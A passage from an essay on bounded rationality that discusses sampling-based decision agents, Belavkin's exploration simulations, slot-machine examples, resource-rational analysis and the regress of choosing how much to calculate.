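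Suppose this agent can take a sure 3 or a gamble that pays 4 with unknown probability, and considers every probability equally likely. Each draw from the gamble costs 0.03. Before drawing, the agent values the gamble at 2. After k wins and no losses, it puts the chance of another win at (k + 1)/(k + 2), so the gamble becomes worth more than 3 only after three straight wins. The best plan is to draw up to four times, taking the sure 3 at the first loss or the gamble after four wins. Four wins occur a fifth of the time and raise the gamble's value to 3.33, so the plan adds 0.067 to the average payoff before costs. It takes 2.08 draws on average, which cost 0.0625. If each draw cost more than 0.032, the agent would do better to take the sure 3 without drawing.

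This agent still makes mistakes. When the true chance of winning is 80%, it takes the gamble only 41% of the time, about half as often as the one-draw agent. But when every chance of winning is equally likely, it averages 3.004 after paying for its draws, while the one-draw agent averages 2.83 even if its draws are free.

The improvement requires a lot of calculation. An agent that looked only one draw ahead would never start sampling, because no single result could change its initial choice. The agent has to compare whole plans, and DRMacIver assumes it can do this perfectly. His agent samples because it lacks information about the lotteries, but an ordinary sampling agent may know the probabilities and sample to avoid calculating with them, so this stopping rule would require too much calculation for it.

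### When random choice beats maximising

Belavkin (2005), in *Acting Irrationally to Improve Performance in Stochastic Worlds*, found that a sampling agent could collect almost twice as many rewards as one that maximised estimated utility. The agents moved along a row of five cells where rewards appeared at random. At each step, they could go left, go right or stay. They learned by counting the successes and failures of each action in each cell.

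Belavkin compared three rules for using these counts. One agent, the maximiser, took the action with the highest estimated utility. Another used the one-draw procedure, drawing one possible result for each action and taking the action with the best result. The third picked actions at random in proportion to how often they had led to success. The random agents did about as well as the maximiser when rewards appeared equally often in all five cells, and outperformed it by almost two to one when rewards appeared only in alternate cells.

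Belavkin attributes this to exploration. The random agents kept trying different actions and so learned more about their world. We can see the problem with the maximiser in a simpler case. Suppose one slot machine pays 60% of the time and another 80%. The maximiser starts with one imaginary win and one imaginary loss for each, tries the worse machine first, and leaves it only if its estimate of that machine's chance of paying falls below one half. A third of the time, the estimate never falls that low, so the maximiser never tries the better machine. A one-draw agent will soon try it, because half of its draws from an untried machine are wins.

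That argument supports exploring, but sampling is a crude way to explore. Even after the one-draw agent has learned both probabilities accurately, it plays the better machine only 60% of the time and wins 72% of its games. An agent that tried each machine a hundred times and then always played the one that had won more often would win almost 80% of its games in the long run.

The maximiser in these simulations doesn't maximise expected utility over the whole series of choices either, because it considers only the next reward and ignores the value of what it might learn. Icard notes that an agent with prior beliefs about the machines can in principle calculate the best balance between exploring and collecting rewards, and that this strategy doesn't require randomness. The forum post *Worse Than Random* similarly argues that adding randomness to an algorithm helps only if some step was doing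 worse than random. Its example is a program that tries to open a combination lock by entering 0-0-0-0 repeatedly. Random combinations would be an improvement, but trying each combination once would be better still.

### Approximation as a defence

A commenter on LessWrong argued that an agent can have a utility function and still violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, because exact calculation takes too long and the agent approximates instead. Another commenter compared this to computer arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), but this doesn't mean their designers reject the laws of addition. On this view, the axioms describe what the agent aims for, and its choices only approximate that aim.

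A third commenter pointed out that doing more of a calculation doesn't always bring an agent closer to the right answer. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … adds up to about 0.69. Stopping after the first term gives an error of 0.31. Adding 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 uses more terms but gives an error of 0.98, because it includes only the positive ones. An agent that weighs every argument it hears can make the same error when an interested party supplies the arguments, so a small but unbiased sample can be safer.

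Breaking an axiom can make choices more accurate. Psychologists have found that people comparing two streams of evidence tend to discard information about whichever option looks worse at that moment. This can make their choices circular, but it also protects those choices from noise that enters later in the decision.

Many psychologists now judge decisions by a standard that allows for such shortcuts. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes "resource-rational" analysis as including the effort of thinking in the agent's utility function, so the best procedure is the one with the best results after accounting for that effort. A sampler can meet this standard even though it sometimes picks the worse lottery. That choice is still a mistake by the agent's own utility function, but preventing it would have taken more effort than it was worth.

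### Is the standard too lenient?

Critics can object that any behaviour could count as rational by such a standard. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an objective can be constructed for any policy so that the policy optimises it. If a psychologist observes an error and then chooses a penalty for thinking that makes the error optimal, calling it resource-rational does not explain it.

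The standard can rule out some ways of sampling if the problems and the time or effort per sample are fixed in advance. In the choice between a sure 3 and an 80% chance of 4, three draws are worse than one however little time or effort a draw takes, because one draw takes less and earns more on average. Vul and colleagues' prediction about stakes could also have turned out false. But they guessed how much time or effort a sample takes, so their evidence that people adjust their sampling in the right direction is stronger than their evidence that people take the right number of samples.

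Rare disasters are a more serious problem, because a procedure can do well for years before one occurs. Vul and colleagues raise this in a discussion of "Black Swans" and suggest sampling high-stakes states more often than they occur, as utility-weighted sampling does. Brockbank and colleagues note that, with a small sample, an agent can draw outcomes in a way that suits estimating their probabilities or the value of an action, but not both. To oversample the right outcomes, the agent also has to know in advance which ones have high stakes.

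Choosing a procedure is also a decision, which leads to a regress. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) describes models by Halpern and Pass and by Alaoui and Penta in which an agent chooses an algorithm, or decides whether to keep thinking, by comparing the expected improvement with the effort required. This comparison takes effort too. Making it exactly requires another calculation that the agent may not be able to do, and approximating it requires a way to choose the approximation. One of the LessWrong commenters proposed moving up a level to choose the best decision algorithm, but said they didn't know where this would stop.

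The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the difficulty with an agent that can turn left, turn right, or first calculate which is better. If calculating lowers the agent's utility at all, one of the turns has a higher expected utility than calculating, because the agent could take the same turn without calculating first. An ideal agent, which already knows which turn is better, would therefore never calculate, but a real agent would have to calculate to find out. The textbook notes that the requirement to maximise expected utility restricts which act the agent chooses, not how it finds that act, so an agent can satisfy it by following habits and rules of thumb.

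Habits can also stop the regress in practice, because learning, evolution or a designer can choose a procedure once for many decisions. If finding a good procedure takes 100 units of effort and the agent uses it 10,000 times, the search adds only 0.01 units to each choice. But the agent may apply the procedure to problems it doesn't suit. A commuter who chooses a road by recalling one trip on each may lose a few minutes on some mornings, while someone who decides whether to insure a house the same way will usually recall a year without a fire and leave the house uninsured.
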